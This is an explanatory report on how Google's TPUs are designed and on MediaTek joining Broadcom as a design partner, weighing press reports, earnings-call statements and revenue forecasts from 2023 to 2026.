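# MediaTek as Google's second TPU design partner alongside Broadcom

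## How a TPU is designed and made, and what a design partner does

Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own chips for training and running AI models. For about a decade, it relied on the American company Broadcom to turn those designs into chips that a factory could make. In March 2025, the news site The Information reported that Google would also work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. MediaTek's first AI chip for a large US cloud company reached production in late 2026. MediaTek does not name the customer, but press and analysts believe it is Google. Chief executive Rick Tsai told investors that initial shipments had begun in September, as Blackwood reports in *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results* (2026).

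A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one customer or one kind of work. Few companies have all the skills needed to produce one, and a design partner supplies the ones the customer lacks. Broadcom does this work and also has large businesses in networking chips, wireless chips and software. MediaTek built its business on phone processors. Phones brought in 49% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 37% in the third. Both companies have their advanced chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips only to other firms' designs. Adding a second design partner therefore does not by itself give Google a second manufacturer.

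### From architecture to server

Work on a TPU starts with the architecture, which Google designs itself. It decides what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how it connects to other chips. For the eighth generation, Google chose to make two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which means running a trained model. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), of Google Cloud, explain why in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. Training involves many irregular memory lookups, so the 8t has a dedicated unit for them alongside its matrix-multiplication unit. The 8i has three times the on-chip memory of its predecessor, so it can keep more of the data from a long conversation on the chip.

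In the next stage, logic design, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, including what each register holds at each clock tick. They then simulate it for months, because mistakes are very expensive to fix once the chip has been manufactured. Either Google or its design partner can do this work, and accounts of how Google and Broadcom have divided it differ somewhat. Android Central's *Google could be peering in MediaTek's direction*, which relays The Information, says Broadcom designs TPUs from Google's blueprints. TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design* says Broadcom co-develops the core architecture, while Google leads the core design alone on the MediaTek project. The division of work may well have changed between TPU generations.

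Physical design turns the chip's logic into a layout that can be manufactured. Engineers rely heavily on software to place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, distribute power and the clock signal, and check that every signal arrives in time. The layout must follow the rules of a specific TSMC process, so much of the work has to be redone when the process changes. A customer with a large enough team can do physical design itself, but for TPUs it has been the main part of Broadcom's job.

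When the layout passes its checks, the designers send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. TSMC makes a set of masks, uses them to print the circuits layer by layer onto silicon wafers over several months, and returns the first samples for testing. If testing reveals a serious fault, TSMC has to make new masks and the designers have to wait again for samples. Once the design is sound, someone has to order and pay for wafers in volume, often long before the chips bring in any revenue. Broadcom has managed that relationship with TSMC for TPUs.

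The cut pieces of silicon, called dies, then go into a package with their memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips supplied by specialist memory makers. It has to sit right beside the processor to supply data fast enough. The TPU 8t can perform 12.6 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and read 6,528 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so a program that performs fewer than roughly 1,900 operations for every byte it reads leaves part of the chip idle. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer of wiring finer than any ordinary circuit board's. Intel sells a rival method, EMIB-T. TechPowerUp carried a Broadcom announcement describing a package with four compute dies, one die for input and output, and six HBM modules, though Broadcom did not identify it as a TPU.

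Each die is tested on the wafer, because one bad die can ruin a package full of expensive memory, and the finished package is tested again. The partner handles packaging and quality testing, according to a member of Google's TPU team quoted by The Information. The partner then delivers the chips, and so far the customer has been responsible for putting them onto boards and into racks. On its April 2026 earnings call, MediaTek (2026) said that it was discussing whole racks with customers, but that its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 included only chips.

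### Compute die, I/O die and SerDes

Large AI chips increasingly put arithmetic and communication circuits on separate pieces of silicon, called dies, while simpler chips still combine them on one. The compute die does the arithmetic, and the I/O die moves data between the compute die and everything outside the package. One reason for the split is that factory equipment limits how large a die can be. Another is that communication circuits benefit much less than arithmetic circuits from the newest and most expensive manufacturing process, so it can make sense to build them on an older one.

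The split also lets different companies design different parts of one chip. Google describes the TPU 8i as divided this way, with two main processing cores on "core dies" and an engine for combining their results on a separate "chiplet die", though Gupta and Mugazambi do not say who designed which. According to the March 2025 report, MediaTek would handle the input/output modules and Google most of the rest. Analysts have assumed the same. On the April call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether MediaTek could do more than the I/O die on its next project, and Tsai answered that the company could not comment on a customer's chip architecture.

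A circuit called a SerDes, short for serializer/deserializer, makes the I/O die hard to design. The edge of a chip has room for only so many connections, so moving more data means sending more through each one. A SerDes takes data from many slow parallel wires inside the chip and sends it out as a rapid stream of pulses over a few wires. A second SerDes at the far end spreads the data across parallel wires again. MediaTek is developing a version that runs at 400 gigabits a second. In the most common encoding today, each pulse takes one of four voltage levels and so carries two bits. At 400 gigabits a second, each pulse would last five trillionths of a second, in which time the signal travels less than a millimetre along a circuit board.

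The pulses weaken and smear into one another before they reach the other end, so the receiver has to recover both their levels and their timing from a degraded signal. Because the circuit is analogue, software cannot simply regenerate it for each new factory process, as it largely can with ordinary logic. A specialist team has to redesign it, have test chips made and measure them. A weak SerDes can also spoil an otherwise good chip, so companies that could in principle build their own often pay for a design that already works. Links between dies inside one package cover much shorter distances and are easier to drive, but they also need proven circuits. MediaTek lists both kinds of link among what it offers chip customers.

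The quality of these links matters more for a TPU than for a processor working alone. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. The TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM, so storing the model takes five chips, and training it takes far more memory. Google connects up to 9,600 of these chips in one pod. They constantly exchange partial results, and when an exchange is slow, the arithmetic units that need the data sit idle.

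Distance across the network adds to the delay. For training, Google arranges chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data crosses at most half of each ring. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that for 1,024 chips laid out 8 by 8 by 16, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8, or 16 hops from chip to chip. That is tolerable when chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours, but many newer models send each piece of text to whichever chips hold the relevant part of the model, which could be anywhere in the network. Google therefore changed the wiring for the TPU 8i. Four chips form a ring on a board, eight boards form a fully connected group, and optical switches join up to 36 groups, which cuts the longest route to seven hops. Each board has 16 outward connections and uses 11 of them within its group. A flatter network like this needs many fast links per board, and the SerDes sets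 how fast each link can run.

### How the partner earns its money

*Broadcom's Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) describes a custom ASIC business as a group that designs chips for an outside customer and builds its own core circuit designs into them. By this description, the customer can hand over a little of the work or nearly all of it.

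| Arrangement | What the customer does | What the partner does | Partner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit designs | Designs the chip and fits the licensed block into it | Supplies a proven block, such as a SerDes | A licence fee, sometimes a royalty on each chip |
| Turnkey service | Supplies the architecture and some or all of the logic | Completes the design, buys wafers, packaging and other parts, sells finished chips | An engineering fee, then a price per chip that includes a mark-up |
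| Customer-owned tooling (COT) | Takes over more of the physical design and deals with the manufacturer itself | Supplies particular blocks and help with particular steps | Fees for those blocks and services, with no mark-up on wafers |

Real contracts mix these arrangements. A turnkey partner normally includes its own SerDes in the price, and a customer moving towards COT may keep licensing the partner's SerDes for years.

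The arrangement also affects how to interpret a partner's sales figures. In a hypothetical example, the wafers, packaging and memory for a chip cost $4,000 and the partner sells it for $5,000, keeping $1,000, a gross margin of 20%. If the customer instead buys $2,500 worth of memory directly, the partner's costs fall to $1,500 and it charges $2,500. It still keeps $1,000 for the same engineering, but its revenue has halved and its margin has doubled to 40%. David Ku, MediaTek's chief financial officer, said on the April call that gross margin on these projects varies with the business model.

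MediaTek has not published its terms, but its statements fit turnkey service best. It describes its contribution as design, integration and supply chain execution, and Tsai based the 2027 forecast on manufacturing capacity that MediaTek had already secured. A firm that only licensed circuits would not need manufacturing capacity. Blackwood also notes that MediaTek's inventories rose 56% in the third quarter of 2026, just before volume production. One would expect such a rise at a company buying parts for chips it will sell whole, although MediaTek did not explain it.

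A design partner's role can shrink over time, because a customer that learns enough from its partner needs less from it on a later chip. On the April call, Tsai said that helping customers "enhance their own capability" was central to how MediaTek works with them. When Laura Chen of Citi later asked what COT would do to MediaTek's profits, he replied that MediaTek would provide different degrees of value to different customers and that the market was growing fast enough not to worry.

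### How far back Broadcom's role goes

The best first-hand evidence for Broadcom's part in the TPU is what it told US securities regulators in April 2026: that it had signed a long-term agreement with Google to "develop and supply" future generations of the chip. This confirms the kind of work Broadcom does, but only for future chips.

Evidence for the earlier years comes mostly from press and analysts. Android Central dates the start of the partnership to the first TPU, in 2015. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports seven co-designed generations since 2014. The one-year difference probably doesn't matter, since Google was already using the first TPU in its data centres in 2015 and must have designed it before then.

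Patel and colleagues recount that Broadcom's custom-chip unit came from LSI, which Avago agreed to buy in late 2013. Avago then agreed to buy Broadcom in 2015 and took its name. If the unit worked on the first TPU, it was therefore not part of a company called Broadcom at the time. A reader commenting on a history of the TPU by Babbage, who writes a newsletter on old chips, reasons that Google's partner in 2013 would have been LSI, and adds that Google long kept quiet about its partners. This is a sensible guess based on the corporate history, but no document supports it.

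It is harder to establish that Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner before MediaTek than that it was involved. In June 2024 JPMorgan's analysts wrote that Broadcom had won the design of the seventh-generation TPU, making seven generations it had "helped Google bring to market", as reported in *Broadcom has recently won Google's next-gen AI ASIC chip design* (2024). Other firms could still have done smaller parts of the work. None of these accounts names another design partner before MediaTek, but none cites a contract that would have ruled one out. The evidence supports little more than calling Broadcom the sole known partner in that period.

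Even that is doubtful for the seventh generation, which Google sells as Ironwood. JPMorgan attributed it to Broadcom, partly on the basis of its own research, while some coverage in March 2025 linked MediaTek to it. Peddie (2026) writes in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets*, without giving a source, that MediaTek designed Ironwood's SerDes die and supplied it as a licensed design. Ironwood became generally available in late 2025, most of a year before MediaTek shipped what it calls its first AI accelerator, so if MediaTek contributed to Ironwood, it did not sell the finished chip.

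## What was reported from unnamed sources, 2023 to 2025

### Two reports in 2023

In June 2023, Taiwan's Economic Daily, citing unnamed sources, reported that MediaTek would supply its SerDes for a new TPU. The newspaper said TSMC would make the chip on its 5-nanometre process, with tape-out by the end of 2023 and volume production in 2024. MediaTek called the report "false", according to Lu, in *MediaTek denies rumored TPU cooperation with Google*. The denial covered only that arrangement, so it doesn't rule out that the two companies were discussing something else, though there is no evidence that they were.

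On September 21, 2023, The Information reported that Google executives had "extensively discussed" dropping Broadcom as a TPU supplier as early as 2027. One person with direct knowledge of the effort told the publication that executives had set the goal earlier that year, after a months-long standoff over the price Broadcom charged, and that Google would then design the chips entirely in-house. The plan therefore involved no second design partner, and Google would have had to find its own replacement for everything Broadcom supplied, including the SerDes circuits that The Decoder listed among Broadcom's contributions.

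The Information put the possible savings at billions of dollars a year, but JPMorgan's analysts had estimated in May that Broadcom could receive only $3 billion from Google in 2023, according to Reuters' *Google expects no change in its relationship with AI chip supplier Broadcom* (2023). Saving even $2 billion of that would have cut the bill by two-thirds, and Google would still have had to pay for wafers, packaging and memory. The savings estimate makes sense only if it was based on much larger orders by 2027. Orders did grow quickly. By June 2024, the same bank expected the TPU programme to bring Broadcom more than $8 billion that year and more than $10 billion in 2025, according to *Broadcom has recently won Google's next-gen AI ASIC chip design*.

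A Google spokesperson said on the day of the report that the company was "productively engaged with Broadcom and multiple other suppliers for the long ..." and that "we see no change in our engagement", according to Bloomberg's *Broadcom Falls on Report of Google Weighing AI Chip Replacement* (2023). This does not contradict the report, since executives can discuss leaving a supplier in four years' time while the current contract continues. The statement seems to have reassured investors, as Broadcom's shares recovered part of a loss that had reached 4.3%. Broadcom did not respond to either news agency.

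In the same 2023 story, The Information reported that Google had been working since 2022 to replace Broadcom with Marvell, an American chip company, as the supplier of the chips that connect Google's servers to network switches. Marvell declined to comment.

### Little sign of MediaTek in 2024

There appears to be no solid report from 2024, in the Taiwanese press or elsewhere, of MediaTek bidding for TPU work. JPMorgan named Broadcom as Google's partner for the seventh-generation TPU in a June 6 note, the clearest published claim that year about the next TPU.

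MediaTek was open about its wider interest in data centres. At the Computex trade show in Taipei that year, it announced partnerships with Nvidia and the processor designer Arm, and planned to develop server chips from Arm's designs. TechInsights' *MediaTek's takes on cloud custom silicon* asked who the customers would be. A large chip usually takes well over a year to design, so a TPU due for production in 2026 suggests that Google and MediaTek were talking by some point in 2024, though this is a guess.

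### The report of March 17, 2025

The story that MediaTek would become a TPU partner came from Qianer Liu of The Information, whom TipRanks credited by name. Reuters summarised it the same day, and The Edge Malaysia carried that summary in *Google preparing to partner with Taiwan's MediaTek on next AI chip* (2025). Google, MediaTek and Broadcom did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Laoyaoba, a Chinese chip-news site, gave more detail about who had said what, and Android Central quoted some of the original wording. With these two reports, most of the claims can be matched to a type of source.

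| Claim | Kind of source | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek will work on the next TPU, for production in 2026 | People involved in the project | The Edge Malaysia |
| Google has not cut ties with Broadcom | A Broadcom employee | The Edge Malaysia |
| MediaTek charges less per chip and has strong ties to TSMC | People at TSMC and Broadcom | Laoyaoba |
| Google will do most of the design | Sources not described further | Laoyaoba |
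| MediaTek will handle the input/output modules | One of two people involved in the project | Android Central |
| MediaTek will handle packaging and quality testing | A member of Google's TPU team | Android Central |
| MediaTek will place the orders with TSMC | People familiar with the matter | Laoyaoba |

Some of these sources were in a better position to know than others. People working on a chip should know when it is due and which company is designing which part, although only one of them seems to have described the input/output work. The Broadcom employee had an obvious interest in saying that the Google business was safe, but would also have known if it had ended.

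The claim about price is harder to assess because neither source worked for Google or MediaTek. Someone at TSMC would know what MediaTek paid for wafers, but not necessarily what it charged Google for a finished chip. Someone at Broadcom would know Broadcom's price but might have heard MediaTek's only second-hand. Both sources could still have been right, since customers often tell one supplier what another has offered.

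Unlike in the 2023 plan, Google would keep Broadcom and add MediaTek under the reported arrangement, instead of designing everything itself. If the account of who did what was correct, Google would still do more of the design than it had with Broadcom, so the MediaTek project looks like a partial version of what executives had reportedly wanted two years earlier.

### What other outlets added

It is unclear whether The Information was the source of the contrast with Broadcom, which reportedly co-develops the core chip. TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025), published a day later, credits the contrast to Economic Daily News, while Laoyaoba attributes almost the same comparison to The Information's sources. There are two separate accounts of how the companies divided the work only if Economic Daily News had its own informants and was not summarising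 The Information.

Reuters also gave an estimate of Google's spending on TPUs in 2024, $6 billion to $9 billion, citing the research firm Omdia. Omdia (2024) had published the estimate three months before the MediaTek story. It started from Broadcom's target of $12 billion in AI revenue for the year and calculated how much of it Google's TPUs might account for, depending on the split between processors and networking chips. Omdia also noted that "this figure" included a substantial number of chips for Meta, but didn't make clear whether it meant the TPU estimate or Broadcom's total. The range is plausible, since JPMorgan's forecast of just over $8 billion falls inside it. But it is an estimate of Broadcom's sales, and Google had not disclosed its spending.

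Other outlets then repeated the figure but described it differently. Android Central called it the cost of creating the sixth-generation TPU. TechNode called it spending on development and manufacturing, although an estimate based on Broadcom's revenue would leave out the salaries of Google's own engineers.

The account of MediaTek's role changed too. Liu and Li, in *MediaTek deepens ties with Google, takes fight to Broadcom*, wrote that MediaTek was reportedly poised to replace Broadcom as Google's primary partner on the next TPU. Ijaz, in *Google Is Teaming Up With MediaTek For Its Seventh-Generation AI Chip*, wrote that Google was "switching from Broadcom", but later wrote that it was not ending the relationship. Android Central's summary can be read as saying that MediaTek would design most of the chip, including the processor, immediately before quoting the sentence that limits MediaTek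 to input/output modules. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly partnering with MediaTek for next-generation TPU production* (2025) described MediaTek as producing the chips, although TSMC would manufacture them.

Later in 2025, Peddie wrote in *Ironwood chetyorka* that Google had "announced" the partnership in March, but Google made no such announcement that month. The article also puts Google's 2025 TPU spending at over $9 billion, without citing a source. That figure resembles the top of Omdia's range for 2024.

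### Whether the chip was Ironwood

The most persistent change was to the chip's generation. Reuters wrote only of the TPU's "next version", but it also mentioned that Google had released its sixth generation in late 2024, so readers could easily conclude that the next one was the seventh. TrendForce did so on March 18 and attributed the number to Reuters. TechPowerUp and Ijaz also used it. In April 2025 Google unveiled Ironwood, its seventh generation, and the MediaTek story became associated with that name.

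Ironwood cannot be a chip that TSMC starts making in 2026, because cloud customers could already rent it in 2025. When Google unveiled Ironwood, it was due to reach those customers by the end of the year, according to XPU.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*, and a history on Google's developer site confirms that it did. MediaTek puts production of its first AI accelerator in the fourth quarter of 2026.

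Taiwanese coverage from December 2025 suggests how the confusion lasted. Economic Daily News was by then calling MediaTek's first TPU the "v7e", according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025). Liu, in *MediaTek secures Google V7e chip order, eyes 2M units by 2027*, expected it to ship from the second half of 2026. Google has used the letters e and p for different versions of a generation, as in the v5p. When Ironwood appeared, The Next Platform presumed in *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) that it would be called the v7p. On this reading, the seventh generation was to have two chips, Ironwood and a cheaper one from MediaTek.

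Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026 and did not bring out a v7e. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* placed MediaTek's arrival alongside Broadcom in that generation. Mujtaba, in *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips*, attributed the inference chip to MediaTek and the training chip to Broadcom. The December reports described the v7e as MediaTek's first TPU, due to ship in late 2026. Analysts now link a chip with the same description to the eighth generation, so the two are probably the same chip under different generation numbers. If so, the outlets that wrote "seventh generation" in March 2025 may have been using the supply chain's name for it, and the mistake was to equate it with Ironwood.

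This mistake persisted. Wccftech's *MediaTek's Work On The Google TPU v7 To Boost Dimensity 9600's Efficiency* cites the March 2025 reports as evidence that Google had asked MediaTek to design Ironwood's input/output modules. As late as June 2026, TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* credited MediaTek with input/output work on both the seventh and eighth TPU generations.

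Peddie's unsourced claim that MediaTek licensed a SerDes design for Ironwood would fit these dates, because a customer can put a licensed circuit in its chip long before the licensor ships one of its own. The 2023 Economic Daily story also described a SerDes deal, but for a 5-nanometre chip due in 2024, whereas Ironwood is a 3-nanometre chip that came out a year later.

Peddie's other articles do not settle the matter. In *Ironwood chetyorka*, he credits both MediaTek and Broadcom with SerDes work on Ironwood and dates the chip's debut to 2026. In *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, he describes the chip as "co-designed with Broadcom". A licence would in any case differ from the deal The Information reported, in which MediaTek would order chips from TSMC and oversee their packaging and testing.

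### How the reports have held up

Google did not drop Broadcom. Their agreement runs through 2031, and The Next Web (2026) concludes from it that Google appears to have abandoned the idea. The 2023 report may still have been accurate, because The Information described a goal and discussions, and companies often change such plans. A leak about leaving a supplier can also help a customer negotiate on price. There is no evidence that Google arranged this one, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the 2027 date as a firm plan.

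The March 2025 report has proved more accurate on the points that outsiders can check. MediaTek's first AI accelerator went into production in 2026, though MediaTek has not named the customer, and Broadcom has kept its TPU business. This makes the other claims from people on the project more believable. It gives less support to the claim about price, which came from different sources.

Articles that repeat the story add almost no evidence. Taiwan News, for example, cited SiliconANGLE for the input/output modules, and SiliconANGLE had taken the detail from The Information. The December 2025 report from Economic Daily News is more useful because it cites supply chain sources on orders and production, which are separate matters from those in the March story. It supports the claim that MediaTek has a project for Google. The only source that can be traced with confidence for the division of work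 inside the chip is still one person on the project, who spoke more than a year before the chip went into production.

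## What MediaTek, Google and Broadcom have said on the record

MediaTek has said the most of the three companies, because its shareholders want to know how much the new business will earn. On its earnings calls, it regularly gives forecasts for what it calls its first AI accelerator project. The calls also give some idea of which of analysts' guesses its executives will confirm.

### Forecasts for the first project

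In October 2025, Tsai expected $1 billion of revenue from cloud AI chips in 2026 and "multiple billions" from the first project in 2027, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). In February, MediaTek (2026) changed the 2026 figure to "more than" $1 billion, and it has raised its forecasts on each call since. The market size in the table is MediaTek's own estimate of demand for custom AI chips in data centres.

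| Call | Revenue in 2026 | Revenue in 2027 | Market estimate | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | $1 billion | Multiple billions | About $50 billion in 2028 | 10–15% |
| February 4, 2026 | More than $1 billion | Multiple billions | Up to $70 billion in 2028 | 10–15% |
| April 30, 2026 | About $2 billion in the fourth quarter | Multiple billions | $70–80 billion in 2027 | 10–15% |
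| July 31, 2026 | More than $2 billion | Substantial growth | $80 billion in 2027 | 15–20% |
| October 30, 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion | $80 billion in 2027 (implied) | About 20% |

Some of these forecasts cover all of 2026 and others only the last quarter, but the difference is small because MediaTek expected little or no accelerator revenue before October.

The $16 billion follows from the target that MediaTek (2026) set in July, which was 15% to 20% of an $80 billion market, or $12 billion to $16 billion. By October Tsai expected the top of that range. Both the revenue and the market size are MediaTek's own forecasts. In April Tsai called the market estimate "first order in nature", and if the market turned out to be worth $100 billion, the same revenue would be a 16% share. The market also includes custom chips for other cloud companies, so the 20% is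 not MediaTek's share of Google's TPUs. In December Peddie still gave the target as 10% to 15%, which MediaTek had replaced in July.

The $16 billion from a single chip project would equal more than four-fifths of MediaTek's 2025 revenue, which was $19.1 billion. The fourth-quarter forecast of $2.5 billion is equivalent to $10 billion a year, and reaching $16 billion would require an average of $4 billion a quarter. Analysts had already assumed growth of this kind. In August, their consensus forecast for MediaTek's AI chip revenue in 2027 was NT$535 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), or about $17 billion at the exchange rate MediaTek uses for its guidance.

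All of that revenue would come from one customer. MediaTek does not expect a second to contribute until 2028, as Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*.

### Shipments and revenue so far

The only evidence that shipments began in September is Tsai's statement on the October 30 call. Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026) and EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026) both report it from that call, so they count as one source. The statement is probably true, since a chief executive has little to gain from misstating something that can be checked against the next set of accounts. In July MediaTek had scheduled production for the fourth quarter, so the September chips may have been a small first batch, or the schedule may have moved up slightly.

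It is less clear whether MediaTek has booked much revenue from the accelerators. The company does not report accelerator sales separately, and Ku said in April that it would consider doing so from 2027. Its inventory rose from 102 days' worth at the end of June to 127 at the end of September, and its operations used NT$4.3 billion of cash in that quarter after generating NT$24.3 billion in the previous one. Sean (2026), in the newsletter article *Shipped Chips*, infers that most of the first accelerators were still in stock. This seems reasonable, although MediaTek also stocks phone chips and other products, and it launched a new flagship phone processor in the same quarter.

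October's sales also leave the question open. At MediaTek's assumed exchange rate, $2.5 billion is about NT$79 billion, more than a third of the NT$210.1 billion to NT$221.8 billion in company-wide revenue that it expects for the fourth quarter. Its October revenue was NT$55.0 billion, 0.7% less than in September, according to *蔡力行喊多買自家股票！ 聯發科晶片爆發投顧目標價喊破這價* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網. To meet the forecast, revenue in November and December would have to average about NT$78 billion to NT$83 billion a month, at least 40% more than in October.

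MediaTek's flat October sales could still include some accelerator revenue. Excluding the accelerator, the company's guidance implies NT$131 billion to NT$143 billion in other sales, 15% to 22% below its third-quarter total. If those other sales had already started to fall in October, accelerator sales may have made up the difference. MediaTek's *investor relations* page says November's sales will be released on December 10. A large jump would be the first sign in the accounts that the chip is selling in volume.

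### How MediaTek describes its role

MediaTek called its customer a "US hyperscale customer" (a company that runs very large data centres) in April and a "major US CSP customer" (cloud service provider) in July. It has described its work for this customer only in general terms. In February Tsai twice called the arrangement "hybrid" but did not explain on that call what it combined. Tsai may have meant that the customer designs the compute die while MediaTek supplies communication circuits and manages production, but this is a guess. The word could also mean that the terms differ between customers or projects.

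Analysts used the more specific terms. On the same call, Laura Chen of Citi asked whether the business model would change from what she understood it to be, "mainly doing SerDes and also the turnkey service". Tsai did not use her terms or object to them, but replied that the model would remain hybrid, that MediaTek was contributing more to the next chip, and that the customer was contributing more as well.

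The term "I/O die" also comes from an analyst, Bruce Lu, who used it in a question in April. Tsai would not discuss the architecture, but he said MediaTek was adding value in both silicon and packaging, and he mentioned its SerDes and die-to-die circuits. The company has therefore confirmed that it supplies SerDes technology for this work, but not that it designed a separate I/O die or left the compute die to the customer.

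The evidence for turnkey service is stronger, although MediaTek avoids the term. It has secured manufacturing capacity, and in July it told investors that it also creates value for data centre customers by "orchestrating" other components, such as memory and the substrates on which chip packages are built. But the July statement described its data centre business in general and did not mention the first project.

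MediaTek has said a little about why the customer wanted the chip. In February, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether the chip was meant for different work than the competitor's, since most demand had been for the most powerful processors. Tsai said that was a question for the customer. He added that the design had begun years earlier, when AI was at a different stage, and that the customer had considered its internal needs and those of outside users. This would fit Google, which uses TPUs for its own products and rents them out, but other cloud companies also use their chips both ways.

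### Whether anyone has named Google

Google does not appear to have publicly named MediaTek as a TPU partner, either in its TPU announcements of April and November 2026 or through one of its executives. Gupta and Mugazambi credit no outside designer in their technical account of the eighth generation. MediaTek has not named Google as the customer either. Tsai mentioned Google on the April call, but as one of several companies developing AI agents and as the maker of Android.

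The questions on that call came closer to identifying the customer. Sunny Lin of UBS referred to a product that MediaTek's client had released "last week". Google had announced the TPU 8t and TPU 8i eight days before the call. Tsai answered that "there are two chips" and that both could do the job, so he accepted that the customer had just introduced a pair. Later, Hariharan said that MediaTek's "bigger competitor" had signed a five-year deal with "the customer". Broadcom had disclosed its long-term agreement with Google the same month.

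Neither Tsai nor Ku corrected these descriptions, but their silence alone proves little, because executives bound by confidentiality sometimes let a mistaken premise pass. Tsai's remark about two chips is better evidence, because he volunteered a detail that matched Google's announcement. Google is therefore very likely the customer, though MediaTek had still not named it.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also invested in MediaTek. According to Reuters, it took part in the $3.9 billion sale of convertible bonds that MediaTek announced in August, and *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026) also lists it as an investor. Nvidia bought $3.5 billion of the bonds, which leaves at most $0.4 billion for Alphabet. The purchase is weak evidence about TPUs, since MediaTek also makes processors for Android phones and Alphabet could have wanted to support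 that business.

### Which eighth-generation chip is MediaTek's

Much of the press, including Mujtaba, attributes the TPU 8t training chip to Broadcom and the TPU 8i inference chip to MediaTek. In November an analyst at a Taiwanese investment adviser did the same and added that MediaTek's inference chip was already in mass production, according to 三立新聞網's *看好聯發科！第四季拉貨跳升 摩爾投顧蔡慶龍曝「關鍵數字」* (2026).

Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on the April call. She inferred from what the client had just released that MediaTek's project "should be for training", which she called "a bit surprising". Tsai did not say whether she was right. He said the choice between the two chips depended mainly on how the customer arranged its racks, and that whether a chip was "a T or I" was "second order in nature" compared with the growth of the market. He had an obvious commercial reason not to say which chip it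 was, since confirming either one would have disclosed a customer's plans, and denying the training chip could have disappointed investors who had just heard Lin link it to higher volumes.

TrendForce has also linked MediaTek to the 8t. The most important evidence against the usual attribution comes from Broadcom, which spoke on its September 2026 earnings call of supplying the v8i for Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a large user of TPUs. If "v8i" means the TPU 8i, Broadcom would be supplying the chip that the press assigns to MediaTek.

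The two accounts could be reconciled in several ways. Broadcom could be supplying complete racks that contain a chip MediaTek helped design, though it would be odd for Broadcom to build systems around a competitor's product. Each company could have contributed to both chips. Or people in the supply chain could be using "v8i" for something other than the product Google sells as the TPU 8i, which is more plausible given the earlier confusion over the v7e.

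Analysts and the press generally call MediaTek's chip Zebrafish and Broadcom's Sunfish. These code names identify the design partner more reliably than the product, so the right-hand columns depend on which account is correct.

| Label | Partner usually linked to it | If the usual press account is right | If Lin's inference is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| v7e | MediaTek | Probably TPU 8i | Probably TPU 8t |
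| v8x | MediaTek | Probably TPU 8i | Probably TPU 8t |
| Zebrafish | MediaTek | TPU 8i | TPU 8t |
| Sunfish | Broadcom | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |

More articles support the usual account, but many of them could rely on the same few supply-chain sources. Broadcom's statement deserves more weight than any one of them, because the company knows which chips it supplies and is legally liable for misleading investors. The evidence slightly favors the view that MediaTek worked on the training chip, but that conclusion depends heavily on the meaning of one label, and a plain statement from any of the three companies could overturn it.

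### Whether Google relies less on Broadcom

MediaTek did not start shipping finished TPUs until September 2026, so Google cannot have relied much less on Broadcom for them during most of that year. From 2027, Broadcom's share of the orders could fall even if the number of TPUs Google orders from it does not.

Broadcom could lose share of the cloud customer's chip shipments without selling fewer chips. In November, the Taiwanese adviser forecast that those shipments would double in 2027 and that MediaTek would supply half of them. If the customer received 100 chips in 2026, all from Broadcom, it would receive 200 in 2027, and Broadcom would still supply 100, or half the total.

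A rough calculation by value gives a better result for Broadcom. In February Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley suggested that MediaTek's customer might account for half or more of the custom AI chip market. Ku would not discuss the customer's share, but if Chan was right, Google would spend at least $40 billion of the $80 billion market that MediaTek expects in 2027. MediaTek's $16 billion would be at most 40% of Google's spending, leaving $24 billion or more for other suppliers, chiefly Broadcom. JPMorgan had expected the TPU programme to bring Broadcom a little over $10 billion in 2025. Broadcom could therefore lose a large part of its share and still more than double its TPU sales in two years. This calculation combines forecasts from three sources, so it shows what is possible and is not an estimate of Broadcom's sales.

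Google's agreement with Broadcom, disclosed in April 2026, also runs through 2031, longer than any commitment Google has publicly made to anyone else. Hariharan asked whether MediaTek might sign something similar. Ku answered that outsiders did not know the details of such deals, that "anyone can sign whatever agreement you like", and that revenue was the better test. He did not say that MediaTek would sign one.

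Ku had an interest in playing down a competitor's contract, but his point is fair. Outsiders cannot tell how many chips Google has to buy from a promise to develop and supply them alone. If Google is MediaTek's customer, the agreement also does not seem to have given Broadcom exclusive rights, because MediaTek began shipping five months later and has a second project with the same customer due in 2028.

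A second partner also protects Google against delays at Broadcom, but only if one company's chip can stand in for the other's. Tsai said both eighth-generation chips could do the job, which is probably true for some work. But Google designed the chips and their networks for different uses, so replacing one with the other would usually lose some efficiency. Having two partners on different chips gives Google more bargaining power over the next design than over a chip already in production, which only one partner is ready to supply.

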